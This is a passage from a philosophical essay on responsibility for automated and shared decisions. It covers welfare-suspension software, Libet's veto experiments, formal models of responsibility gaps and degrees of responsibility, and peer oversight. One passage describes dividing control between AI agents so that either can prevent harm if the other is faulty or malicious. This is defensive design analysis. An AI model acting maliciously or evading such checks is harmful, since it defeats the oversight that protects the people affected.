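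Tracing seems to fail if nobody could have foreseen the outcome. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 because the makers of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do. But unpredictability is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew she was leaving the result to chance. Likewise, a director who adopts a program she knows to be unpredictable can foresee that it will treat some claimants wrongly, even if she cannot say which ones. She has a better excuse if she had no reason to expect that kind of error, for example if the employment registry changed its date format overnight without telling anyone and the software misread thousands of records the next morning.

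Tracing is also difficult when people inherit a system. Suppose the director who signed the irrevocable ten-year contract could not have foreseen the harm it would do, and has since retired. Her successor cannot be blamed for signing it, but is in a position like the pilot's. The successor ought to examine the system when she takes over, and may be to blame for later harm if she does not. But if she examines it, finds the fault, warns everyone she can and has no power to change the contract, it is hard to find anything to blame her for, except perhaps staying in the job.

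Some people have no practical way to refuse. A caseworker may be free to resign rather than use the software, but she may also have children to support. In an example from Bernard Williams, a captain tells a traveller named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, because he created the threat and left Jim with only terrible options. Similarly, if the agency punishes caseworkers for questioning the software, much of the responsibility for their approvals moves to the managers who set up the job that way. Responsibility disappears only if those managers, and the people above them, had no reasonable alternative either. This is possible, but an agency would need to show it before using it as an excuse.

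### Blame and repair

If nobody could have foreseen the registry's change, and staff corrected the records as soon as they could, it would be unfair to punish any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts would struggle to enforce criminal responsibility in such cases, however strongly politicians wanted someone to bear it. hn.cbp is right that no individual is to blame in these cases, but the reason is that nobody could have foreseen the problem, which would be true even if every official could have cancelled the suspensions.

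Whether or not anyone was at fault, the agency still owes the claimants their arrears, an explanation and perhaps the late fees on their rent. It can owe all this for the same reason that a careful employer has to pay for the harm a careless driver causes, or that Kiener's lorry driver has to face the parents. Garcia-Godinez notes that a duty to compensate, unlike blame, can sometimes pass to somebody else. For example, an insurer can pay on the agency's behalf. Legislators can therefore make sure in advance that someone will repair the harm, but they cannot make sure that someone will be to blame.

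If the agency can pass the bill to an insurer, it may have little reason to fix anything. But after the first morning of misread records, its managers know that the registry may change its format without notice, so they can no longer plead ignorance of this kind of failure. If they do not add a check and the same failure happens again, they are responsible for the second round of wrongful suspensions.

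## Can people veto their own decisions? The laboratory evidence

A caseworker who cancels a suspension stops something already under way in her office. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have studied whether people can also stop an act already under way in their brains, mostly in experiments where volunteers press buttons. If a person's brain determines what she will do before she is aware of deciding, she may not have custody even of her own movements.

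### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage on the scalp that begins a second or more before people move voluntarily. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of wanting to move when this build-up begins.

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) sat six students in front of a screen on which a spot of light circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. Five of them gave usable data. The students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning when. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. A sensor on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. The readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably for one movement, so the researchers averaged the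 brain recordings from 40 movements at a time.

When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they felt the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before. To check how well they read the dial, Libet also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random times. On average they dated the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early, so the wish may have come only 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They also dated the movement about 85 milliseconds before the muscle activity, which is a reason to treat all these timings as rough.

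Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to prepare a spontaneous act before the person is aware of wanting to act. But once aware, the person still has 150 to 200 milliseconds to veto the act. The students in the experiment reported that they had sometimes felt an urge to act, suppressed it and waited for another.

Libet (1999) revisited these timings and located free will in the veto. On this view, an act begins unconsciously, and the conscious person can let it go ahead or stop it. For example, someone who feels an urge to hit another person can still hold back. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a 2021 review, objects that doing the right thing often means acting, not just suppressing an urge.

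Libet's evidence for the veto was thin. He aligned the brain recordings to the moment the muscle became active, but a suppressed urge produced no muscle activity to align them to. He therefore had only the students' reports that they had stopped an urge to act.

### Looking for the veto in the brain

In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) used a brain scanner to compare acts that people carried out with acts they prepared and then cancelled. The 15 participants chose when to press a button and on which trials to hold back just before pressing. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Area Responsible for ‘Self-Control’ Found in the Human Brain* (2007), a region on the midline of the brain, above the eyes, was active when they held back but not when they pressed. The difference was greatest in the people who held back most often. The neuroscientist Martha Farah, who was not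 involved in the study, suggested calling this ability "free won't".

This type of scanner is too slow to show whether people held back in the last fraction of a second or much earlier. The participants also knew that they were supposed to hold back on some trials, and *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* reports that they did so on 45.5 per cent of them. Some may have decided at the start of a trial not to press, so they had no intention to cancel. The ability to hold back also doesn't seem to depend on one brain region. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* describes later experiments that used different tasks and found a wider network, including areas at the side of the frontal lobes and further back in the brain.

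### A duel with a computer

To find out whether people can stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun, researchers have to detect it while it is building up. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), ten people played a game against a computer. They pressed a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked, winning a point if a light on a screen was green and losing a point if it had turned red. At first the light turned red at random. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train the computer to recognise when a press was coming. In the two later stages, the computer turned the light red whenever it detected a coming press. The players won a point in about two thirds of the trials in the first stage, but in only about one third after that. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes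 the game in detail.

Often the light turned red and the player did not move at all. This could mean that the player had cancelled a press, or that the computer had raised a false alarm. To tell these apart, the researchers had the computer record the time of its prediction but leave the light green in 40 per cent of the later trials. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the player moved. When the light did turn red that early, however, players almost never moved. The red light must therefore have stopped some presses that would otherwise have happened. In the trials where the players stayed still, the recordings also contained a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms, which was absent when the light had turned red at random.

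Schultze-Kraft and colleagues put the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. If the light turned red later than that, players could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before their foot pressed the button. Since the readiness potential began more than a second before the movement, players could still cancel during most of its buildup. The limit probably varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions*, a comparison of ways to time an intention, reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier estimated it at about 130 milliseconds.

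### How late is too late?

Psychologists usually measure stopping with the stop-signal task. Participants respond as fast as they can to a "go" signal, but on a minority of trials a "stop" signal follows it. Researchers traditionally treat this as a race between a process that leads to the movement and another that stops it (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026, *Has stopping stopped making sense?*). When the stopping process wins, nothing visible happens, so researchers have to infer how long stopping took.

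*Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* reports an experiment in which 20 people started to move, on average, 508 milliseconds after a go signal. The researchers adjusted the delay before the stop signal until participants managed to stop about half the time, which happened at an average delay of 253 milliseconds. At that success rate, the stopping process finishes at about the time the movement would normally have started, so it took about 508 minus 253, or 255 milliseconds. The paper's more careful calculation gives 264. A stop signal that comes less than about a quarter of a second before the movement would have begun is usually too late.

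This calculation assumes that the two processes do not affect each other, which is not always true. Inattention can also make stopping look slower than it is, because someone who misses the stop signal does not stop. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording muscle activity directly. In healthy young adults, activity in a muscle that has started to respond begins to fall about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal.

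These results suggest that the darts player reaches a moment when it is too late to stop, which is a problem for Levy's condition. If a child runs in front of the board a tenth of a second before he releases the dart, he will probably throw it anyway.

If people notice the wish to move 150 to 200 milliseconds before moving, and the point of no return comes at 200 milliseconds, they notice it too late for Libet's veto. Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate of that point leaves them 20 to 70 milliseconds. But these limits are for stopping in response to a signal, and include the time it takes to see or hear it. A person who changes her mind unprompted doesn't need that time, so she may be able to stop a little later. The experiments do not settle how much later. Brass and Haggard's participants decided for themselves to hold back, but we do not know when. In the game against the computer we know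 when, but a red light made the players stop.

### What the readiness potential is

Alfred Mele doubts that the early brain activity is a decision. It might be an urge, or something that helps to cause one, and people do not act on all their urges. Libet's method adds to this doubt. He used "urge", "intention" and "decision" interchangeably when he told the students what they were timing, and most of them preferred to call it "wanting" or an "urge". *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) makes a similar point with the example of someone who feels like pouring juice over another person's sweater but doesn't.

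Reaction times give Mele some support. According to Weber and colleagues, young adults usually take 200 to 230 milliseconds to make a simple response to a signal. If deciding to move now leads to movement about that quickly, Libet's students probably decided around the time they reported the wish, not 350 milliseconds earlier. The comparison is inexact because people waiting for a signal have already decided what to do when it comes.

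If Mele is right, the players who stopped for the red light may have stopped themselves before they made a decision, rather than overturning one. In another sense, Libet's students had decided long before the readiness potential began. As *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, they had consciously agreed to flex their fingers and had left open only the exact moment.

Another possibility is that much of the readiness potential comes from averaging random fluctuations. Suppose a woman shuts her window whenever the traffic gets too loud. If we averaged recordings of the noise from before each time she shut it, the average would rise gradually. But she did not decide to shut the window when the noise began to rise. Similarly, brain activity may drift up and down, and people may move when it happens to cross a threshold. Averaging the activity before each movement would then produce a smooth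 rise even if nothing in particular had started it. Libet considered a model of this kind in 1983 and replied that something must still trigger the rise before the person is aware of it. That reply fails if the rise appears only because we selected the moments when random drift reached the threshold.

In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 people to press a key when they felt like it, but to stop if they heard a tone. They then asked whether the person had been preparing to press when the tone came. Among the trials with a tone, they found a build-up like the readiness potential only when people failed to stop. When people stopped, it was missing even if they said they had been preparing. The early readiness potential therefore does not seem to mark the start of a conscious intention. Gavenas and colleagues think random drift explains their results best, but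 acknowledge that a steady rise at a different speed on each trial could also explain the usual shape of the readiness potential.

In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compared trials in which 15 people pressed a key to change a picture with trials in which the picture changed by itself. A computer could reliably tell the two apart only from about 100 milliseconds before the change. Reviewers replied that such a small study could easily have missed weaker, earlier signs.

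Other evidence suggests that the brain settles some decisions early. Aflalo (2022) recorded single neurons in people with implanted electrodes and reported that some regions encode movement decisions before the person is aware of them. In mice, *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* found that activity in eight brain areas predicted, up to several seconds ahead, when the animals would act. The preprint concludes that noise affects the timing, but the main cause is a deterministic drive that starts at a different level on each trial and builds faster as the trial goes on.

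The veto may have unconscious causes too. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly. Brain activity before the cue helped predict their choice. This is a problem for Libet if the veto has to come from a conscious mind acting independently of earlier brain activity. It is also a problem for anyone who, like Steward, thinks determinism rules out agency, although a modest statistical link is far from proof of determinism.

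It is much less of a problem for custody, because predicting what someone will do does not show that she could not stop. The computer in the game predicted many presses correctly, and the players still cancelled some of them when the light turned red. To find out whether the mice could have stopped, someone would have to give them a signal to stop.

### From milliseconds to days

Libet and colleagues limited their conclusion to quick, spontaneous movements, and said that people might still consciously start and control acts they had deliberated about. Later work supports this caution. The 2021 review cites experiments in which the readiness potential that Libet found before arbitrary movements did not seem to appear before more deliberate choices. A caseworker's decision about whether to approve a suspension has significant consequences, unlike the timing of the finger movements that Libet's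 students made.

The caseworker probably cannot stop herself from clicking "approve" in the last fifth of a second before her finger moves, but she can cancel the suspension for another seven days. The limit on stopping her finger matters only if the click is final, and then a confirmation screen would help her more than faster reflexes. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns against using brain signals to trigger critical actions for much the same reason, since people would act slightly faster but lose the chance to reconsider.

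Libet's idea that freedom lies in the veto is also hard to apply to office decisions. The students in his experiments vetoed a movement by keeping still, but the caseworker vetoes a decision by pressing "cancel", which is as much a movement as pressing "approve". If people controlled only what they refrained from doing, she would have no control over cancelling. A defender of custody therefore needs a more ordinary claim than Libet's, namely that people can control both what they do and what they refrain from doing.

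The experiments refute one sweeping argument against custody, that people cannot stop an act once their brains have begun to prepare it. But they are a poor guide to whether someone will reconsider a decision over several days. The players were watching for the red light, knew what it meant and only had to keep one foot still. A caseworker with a week to cancel has far more time, but she may never think about the file again. Slow stopping in the laboratory also doesn't mean that someone is bad at changing her mind. Stopping slows with age, so a seventy-year-old will probably do worse than a student at the stop-signal task, but she may well be better at calling off an unwise house purchase.

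## Who could have prevented a shared decision

A woman buying a house on her own can call off the purchase by changing her mind in time. If she is buying it with her brother, whether she can stop it depends on the terms. If the seller needs both signatures, either of them can stop the sale, but neither can make sure it goes through. If one signature binds them both, either can make sure the sale goes through, and the other can't stop it. They take part equally in both cases, but each has a veto only when both signatures are needed.

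Logicians and computer scientists have defined such differences exactly. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. As most of this literature does, they name the idea after Frankfurt, who stated the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* in order to reject it. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, acknowledge in a footnote that he described cases in which it fails. If he was right, these definitions do not settle whom to blame, but we can still use them to identify who had the power to stop a decision, which custody requires.

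### A decision as a tree

Naumov and Tao represent a decision procedure as a tree. The process starts at the root, and at each branching point the combined choices of one or more people determine which branch it follows. Every path ends in a "yes" or a "no". The point of finality is the first point on a path at which only one of these outcomes is still possible.

We work backwards from the endings to find out who can guarantee a "no". A person can guarantee a "no" at a branching point if one of her choices leads, whatever the others choose at that moment, to a "no" or to a later point where she can guarantee one. If she has no say at that moment, every branch must lead to a "no" or to such a later point. She could have prevented a "yes" if she could guarantee a "no" at some point on the path the process actually took.

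This test is strict because the likelihood that others would have cooperated doesn't count. If a person's refusal needed the backing of a colleague who was free to withhold it, she could not have prevented the outcome by herself, even if the colleague would almost certainly have backed her. The test is more lenient about timing, since she needs to have had the power only at some point. Ulysses passes it for his captivity at the mast because he could have called off the plan before his sailors tied him up.

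Someone who could have prevented an outcome is not necessarily to blame for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car, injuring him. In the paper's model, the lorry driver could not have prevented the collision even by braking, but the uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so only the uncle is responsible. Many people would rather blame the lorry driver for following too closely, but the model begins when the light turns yellow, when it was already too late for him to drop back. If the model began a minute earlier, the lorry driver could also have prevented the collision.

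### Two keys and a President

Naumov and Tao's main example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers at the launch site must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one officer cannot turn both. (A second pair of officers has to do the same at another site, but this does not affect the argument.)

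Suppose the President orders a missile launch and two officers turn their keys to carry it out. The President could have prevented the launch by withholding the order, and either officer could have prevented it by not turning a key. Each officer had this power even before the President decided, because there would be no launch without the order, and either officer could still refuse if it came. All three are therefore responsible for the launch.

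Suppose that an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons and the President decides not to retaliate. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused to turn a key, and neither officer could have guaranteed one either. So nobody is responsible for the absence of a launch. The same is true if the President gives the order and one officer refuses, because the other might have refused as well. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap, meaning only that no individual could have prevented what happened.

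It sounds odd to say that a President who decides against retaliation is not responsible for the lack of it. The reason is that the President never had the power to bring retaliation about. Naumov and Tao accept that the President is responsible in another sense, which logicians call "seeing to it". In a procedure where people act in turn, a person sees to an outcome by taking the step that removes the last chance of a different one. The President takes part in the decision in this way by refusing to retaliate.

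### Why closing every gap takes a dictator

In a second example, a Senate of two members votes by paper ballot, and the Vice President breaks ties. The Vice President could have prevented any result that follows a tie. But nobody could have prevented a result the senators agreed on, because if either had voted differently, the Vice President would have broken the tie, perhaps with the same result.

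In another of their examples, a university dean may either decide a matter herself or pass it to three academics, who decide by majority on a paper ballot. This procedure has no gap, because the dean could have prevented any decision the committee makes by keeping the matter and deciding the other way. No committee member could have prevented it. hn.cbp holds that handing over a decision can leave nobody responsible, but here it leaves one person responsible, the dean, who may have handed the matter over to avoid making an unpopular choice. This result depends on counting a power that she gave up before the committee voted. If custody had to last until the point of finality, the committee's decisions would form a gap too.

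Naumov and Tao call a person a dictator at a given moment if she can guarantee either answer at that point. They call a procedure an elected dictatorship if every possible path through it includes such a moment, since the earlier choices in effect select the person who will decide. "Dictator" is a harsh word for this role, which includes a chair about to break a tie with her casting vote.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no procedures with perfect information, in which everyone knows what the others have already done. Such a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because somebody could at some point have settled the matter either way, so she could have prevented whichever answer resulted.

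For the other half, suppose that some path contains no dictator. If nobody on the path could ever guarantee an answer, its outcome is a gap. Otherwise, consider the first moment when someone can guarantee an answer. Call her Ann, and suppose the answer is "no". She is not a dictator, so she cannot also guarantee "yes". If she carries out her plan for "no", the others can respond in ways that never let her guarantee "yes", and the process ends in "no". Ann could not have prevented this outcome. Nobody could have prevented it before her moment came, because nobody could guarantee anything then. Nor could anyone else have prevented it afterwards, because Ann could still guarantee "no". If someone else could guarantee "yes" at the same time, both could use their guarantees, and the process would have to end in both answers. This "no" is therefore a gap.

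The theorem does not hold for decisions with three or more possible outcomes. Suppose one official strikes a candidate off a shortlist of three and another chooses between the remaining two. The first official could have prevented whichever appointment was made by striking that person off, so there is no gap. But neither official could have guaranteed the job to whichever of the three they liked, so neither is a dictator. For yes-or-no decisions, Naumov and Tao conclude that avoiding both gaps and dictators requires a different idea of responsibility.

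### Having a way and knowing it

People often do not know what others have done, so they may be able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. In 2017, two candidates who had tied for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws for it. Suppose Alice holds the straws and Bob picks the wrong one. He could have won by picking the other, but it would be silly to hold him responsible for losing. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a person responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome.

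With this requirement, the theorem no longer gives an exact test for gaps. A procedure has no gap if every path contains somebody who knows how to bring about either answer. It has a gap if some path contains nobody who can bring about either answer and knows how to bring about at least one. Some procedures between these limits have gaps and others do not. For example, if Bob may also withdraw from the race, he knows how to lose and has a way to win, but if he draws the wrong straw, nobody knew how to prevent his defeat.

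Knowing how to prevent an outcome is a narrower requirement than the knowledge condition for blame. A caseworker who could not have discovered that a job record was out of date would still know how to prevent the suspension, by pressing "cancel", so Naumov and Tao's definition would make her responsible for it.

### How many votes would have to change

The strict test gives only a yes or a no, but a person who votes with a large majority seems less responsible for the result than one who votes with a narrow majority. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each voter on the winning side a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's own vote became decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree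 of 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of his six voters has a degree of 1. Voters on the losing side have a degree of 0.

Suppose three officials vote by secret ballot on whether to grant a benefit. The table compares the two definitions under majority rule and under a rule requiring all three to agree.

| Rule | Votes | Who could have guaranteed the opposite result | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
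| Majority | 3–0 either way | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Majority | 2–1 either way | Nobody | 1 for each of the two winners |
| Unanimity | All approve | Each of the three | 1 each |
| Unanimity | One refuses | Nobody | 1 for the refuser |
| Unanimity | Two refuse | Nobody | 1/2 for each refuser |
| Unanimity | All refuse | Nobody | 1/3 each |

The definitions disagree most sharply about the lone refuser. Chockler and Halpern start from the votes as they were cast and change as few of the others as possible. The other two members approved, so his vote alone blocked the application, and his degree of responsibility is 1. Naumov and Tao ask what he could have guaranteed before he knew how anyone else would vote. He could not have guaranteed approval, because either of the others might have refused. The definitions would agree about him if he had voted last, knowing that the others had approved.

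The degrees add up to one and a half for a 3–0 vote and to two for a 2–1 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also don't measure blame in the ordinary sense, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them. For example, a juror who alone holds out against convicting an innocent person has a degree of 1 for blocking the conviction, but she deserves praise.

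Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance with a separate "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she knew. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it has full responsibility for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. For negligent people, we can use what they ought to have known instead of what they knew. A doctor who gives a patient a drug without checking its well-documented side effects then has a high degree of blame, even if she did not know it was dangerous.

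Halpern (2014) admits in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the formula is naive and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election a degree of 1/32 instead of 1/6. The formula's result also depends on how one describes people's options. Suppose one person controls eight votes and another three, and both support the winner. If they must cast their votes as a block, the second person has no responsibility for the result, because the first person's votes would have been enough without hers. If they may split their votes, her degree rises to 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if she had one vote and the other a thousand. Halpern cites some evidence that people judge responsibility in roughly this way, but later experiments suggest that they also consider how many different changes would have made a person's vote decisive.

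### What a majority voter can stop

These definitions let us test hn.cbp's claim that people keep custody of a decision when they distribute it. In one sentence of the essay, hn.cbp says each participant keeps "the capacity to meaningfully alter the outcome". In a three-person majority vote, each voter has this capacity in a sense, since her vote decides the matter whenever the other two split, but she has no veto. If distribution requires only this capacity, then a majority vote distributes a decision without giving any voter custody of it, and the claim is false.

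hn.cbp could instead reserve the word "distribution" for procedures in which every participant really does have a veto. The claim would then be true by definition, but such procedures have a cost that follows from Naumov and Tao's theorem. If two people can each guarantee a "no" from the start, neither can guarantee a "yes", so neither is a dictator and there must be a gap. All the participants are responsible when they act, but there will be some refusals that none of them could have prevented.

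Sometimes nobody could have prevented the more serious outcome. Jiang and Naumov discuss American states in which a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board turns the prisoner down, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have saved him either, because the governor might have refused. If the governor decides first, their positions are reversed. So if a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent, then by the strict test nobody could have prevented his death. Each could veto clemency, but neither could veto the execution. If executions required the approval of both, each could have saved him.

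*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) compares the law-making rules of the American colonies with those that replaced them. In most colonies, a bill needed the consent of the assembly, the governor and the English king. Any of the three could block a bill, but none could pass one alone. The king's refusals were the first complaint in the Declaration of Independence.

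Under the US Constitution, by contrast, Congress can override the President's veto, so Naumov and Tao classify Congress as a dictator. If Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible because both could have made the bill law. This treats Congress as a single person. In reality, no member can pass a bill or override a veto alone, and a majority large enough to pass a bill may fall short of the two thirds of each chamber needed for an override.

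### What people could have done together

Although no majority voter has a veto, any two of the three officials could have changed a 3–0 result by voting together. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) extends the strict test to groups by holding a group to blame for an outcome if its members had a joint plan that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. According to hn.cbp, a group can be responsible only if it has custody as a group. A committee that decides by majority meets this condition even though none of its members has custody individually, so its responsibility does not require each member to have a veto.

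The definition includes groups with irrelevant members. If two officials could have prevented a refusal, so could the same two together with the office cleaner, and Naumov and Tao adopt as an axiom that any larger group containing a blameable group is also blameable. The usual remedy is to blame only the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome. Even then, the results can be unfair, because a group's power to prevent an outcome doesn't show which of its members failed to use it. Suppose two officials vote to refuse a benefit and the third votes to grant it. The third official and either of the others could together have guaranteed that the claimant got her money, so he belongs to a smallest group that could have prevented the refusal, even though he voted to grant the benefit.

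In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. If the members join the group one at a time, each member's share is the amount by which the group's blame rises when that person joins, averaged over every possible order. After a 3–0 vote, no official could have changed the outcome alone, but any two could have together. If we count any such pair as fully to blame, all of the blame is added when the second person joins. Each official is second in a third of the orders, so each receives a third of the blame.

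Friedenberg and Halpern prove that no other method satisfies a set of conditions they consider desirable. Kutz would deny that blame can be divided at all, since he holds each participant in a collective wrong accountable for all of it. The method seems better suited to compensation than to blame, because shares of compensation have to add up to the cost of the harm. It also matters whether the members could have coordinated. Three officials in one room can talk before they vote, but three strangers voting by post may have no way to agree on a joint plan.

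We may be able to explain what is wrong with the individual votes without treating the voters as a group. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote made its death certain. Nearly everyone would still hold all three responsible. One explanation is that each failed to make the best effort available, because voting to spare the cat could only have helped it.

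*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a definition that explains the same verdict by what each voter contributed. A person is responsible if the actual choices of some set of other people left the outcome open, and her choice together with theirs made it certain. One vote against the cat leaves the outcome open and a second makes it certain, so all three voters meet the definition, whereas a person who had voted to spare the cat would not. This comes close to an exact definition of participation, just as the strict test comes close to an exact definition of custody. The cat example suggests that we often blame people for participating.

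### Responsibility for the gap

Somebody may have been able to prevent a responsibility gap even if nobody could have prevented the outcome. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) with two factories on a river. Each has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its load. By the strict test, A is not responsible for the dead fish, because B might have killed them anyway. But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish died, and would have been responsible if it killed them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

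The same reasoning applies to a committee that votes aloud. Suppose three officials vote in turn on whether to suspend a payment, and the first two vote for it. The third can no longer change the result, and neither of the first two could have guaranteed a different one, so no one is responsible for the suspension. But if either of the first two had voted against it, any suspension would have depended on the third official, who would then have been responsible for it. The first two are therefore both responsible for this gap in responsibility.

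There can be a gap at the second level too. If a conference paper goes unreviewed, its assigned reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, we have to look one level higher. Jiang and Naumov prove that when any number of people each act once, in turn, and the result is bad, at least one of them is responsible at some level no higher than the number of people.

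This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because people can have higher-order responsibility without having done anything wrong. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) introduces higher-order responsibility and applies it to a clemency petition that the board supports and the governor turns down. The governor is responsible for leaving the prisoner in prison. The board could have prevented the governor from becoming responsible by rejecting the petition itself, so it is responsible for the governor's responsibility. Nobody would criticise the board for that. In the case of the factories, the obvious complaint against A is that it poisoned the river, and it would be odd to complain that A failed to put B in a position to be blamed.

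Second-order responsibility is more useful for people whose job is to assign decisions, like the conference chair. They can close some gaps by setting the order in which people decide. In an example from Jiang and Naumov's work on gaps, Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a dance competition unless Ann wears the same colour as one of the men. They choose their costumes separately and pick three different colours, so they are disqualified, though none of them could have guaranteed a better result. If Ann chooses last, after seeing what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. Right-of-way rules similarly settle in advance which driver has to prevent a collision. Setting an order does not always help, as the clemency example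 shows.

### Peer oversight

Naumov and Tao call it a diffusion of responsibility when two or more people could each have prevented an outcome. They generally consider this a defect because each person can blame the others. They prove that in procedures where people act one at a time and know what the others have done, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion, and that with just two people, avoiding it requires an outright dictator. A year later, Mohsen and Naumov treat the same overlap as a safeguard. They also focus on harmful outcomes instead of trying to make somebody responsible for every outcome. They say a procedure has peer k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least k participants could have prevented it.

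Their example has six factories around three lakes. Each factory has one load of pollutant and must dump it into one of two lakes. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If a single AI agent directs every factory, only that agent can prevent the harm. Suppose instead that one agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three. Each agent can send one of its loads to each lake. Only two of the other agent's factories can reach any one lake, so no lake receives more than three loads. Either agent can therefore save all the fish, even if the other is faulty or malicious.

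The company in the example had first planned to use three agents, each directing two factories. That plan would also have ensured that two agents could prevent any harm, but the third agent was unnecessary. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if any division of the choices in a procedure achieves k-oversight, then some division among only k agents also achieves it.

The proof assigns each point in the process a number, which is 0 if harm is unavoidable from there and otherwise higher the more bad choices it would take to reach harm. No single choice lowers the number by more than one, and at every point there is a choice that does not lower it. Agent 1 makes every choice at points numbered 1, agent 2 makes every choice at points numbered 2, and so on up to k. A process that starts at k or higher must pass through every number from k to 1 before it reaches 0, so every agent gets at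 least one chance to keep the number from falling.

Mohsen and Naumov also give a method for finding such a division or showing that none exists. The method is efficient relative to the size of the process diagram, but that diagram can be enormous. Six factories with two options each produce 64 possible endings, and thirty would produce more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov study procedures described by a compact set of rules, and prove that checking these for gaps is computationally very hard in general. An agency with complicated rules may therefore be unable to tell whether, for each bad decision, someone could have prevented it.

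The theorem's count of agents does not reflect whether they are likely to fail together. Two copies of the same AI model may make the same mistake, and two caseworkers who rely on the same out-of-date record will probably both approve a wrongful suspension. Security specialists have long followed a related principle, separation of duty, which requires different people to carry out the crucial steps of a process. It works best when those people have different information or different reasons to object.

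Peer oversight also requires the designer to decide in advance which outcome is harmful, because a procedure cannot protect equally against both. If one person can guarantee a "yes" or a "no", whichever she chooses, nobody else can guarantee either answer, and if she sticks to one, only she could have prevented it. Therefore, no yes-or-no procedure can ensure that two people could have prevented every "yes" and two could have prevented every "no". If the benefits agency lets each of two officials grant a new claim alone, so that either can prevent a wrongful refusal, nobody can guarantee that a wrongful claim will fail.

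## When a formal power to override is a real one

In Naumov and Tao's decision trees, an official can stop a decision if one of her options guarantees a "no". In an office, she may have a cancel button but be unable to use it sensibly because the files arrive too fast or the screen leaves out the fact that matters. A formal veto gives its holder permission to stop a decision, and it is effective if she also has the time, information, skill and means to recognise a bad decision and stop it before it becomes final.

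An effective veto requires more than custody does, since an official who never reads the files can still have custody of them. Someone with an effective veto also has some of the knowledge that blame requires, so she can seldom claim that she could not have known the decision was bad.

### Four questions about a stop button

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) treats the power to stop a machine as a combination of equipment and rules, whereas lawmakers tend to picture it as a switch. Perez asks four questions: what people can technically halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

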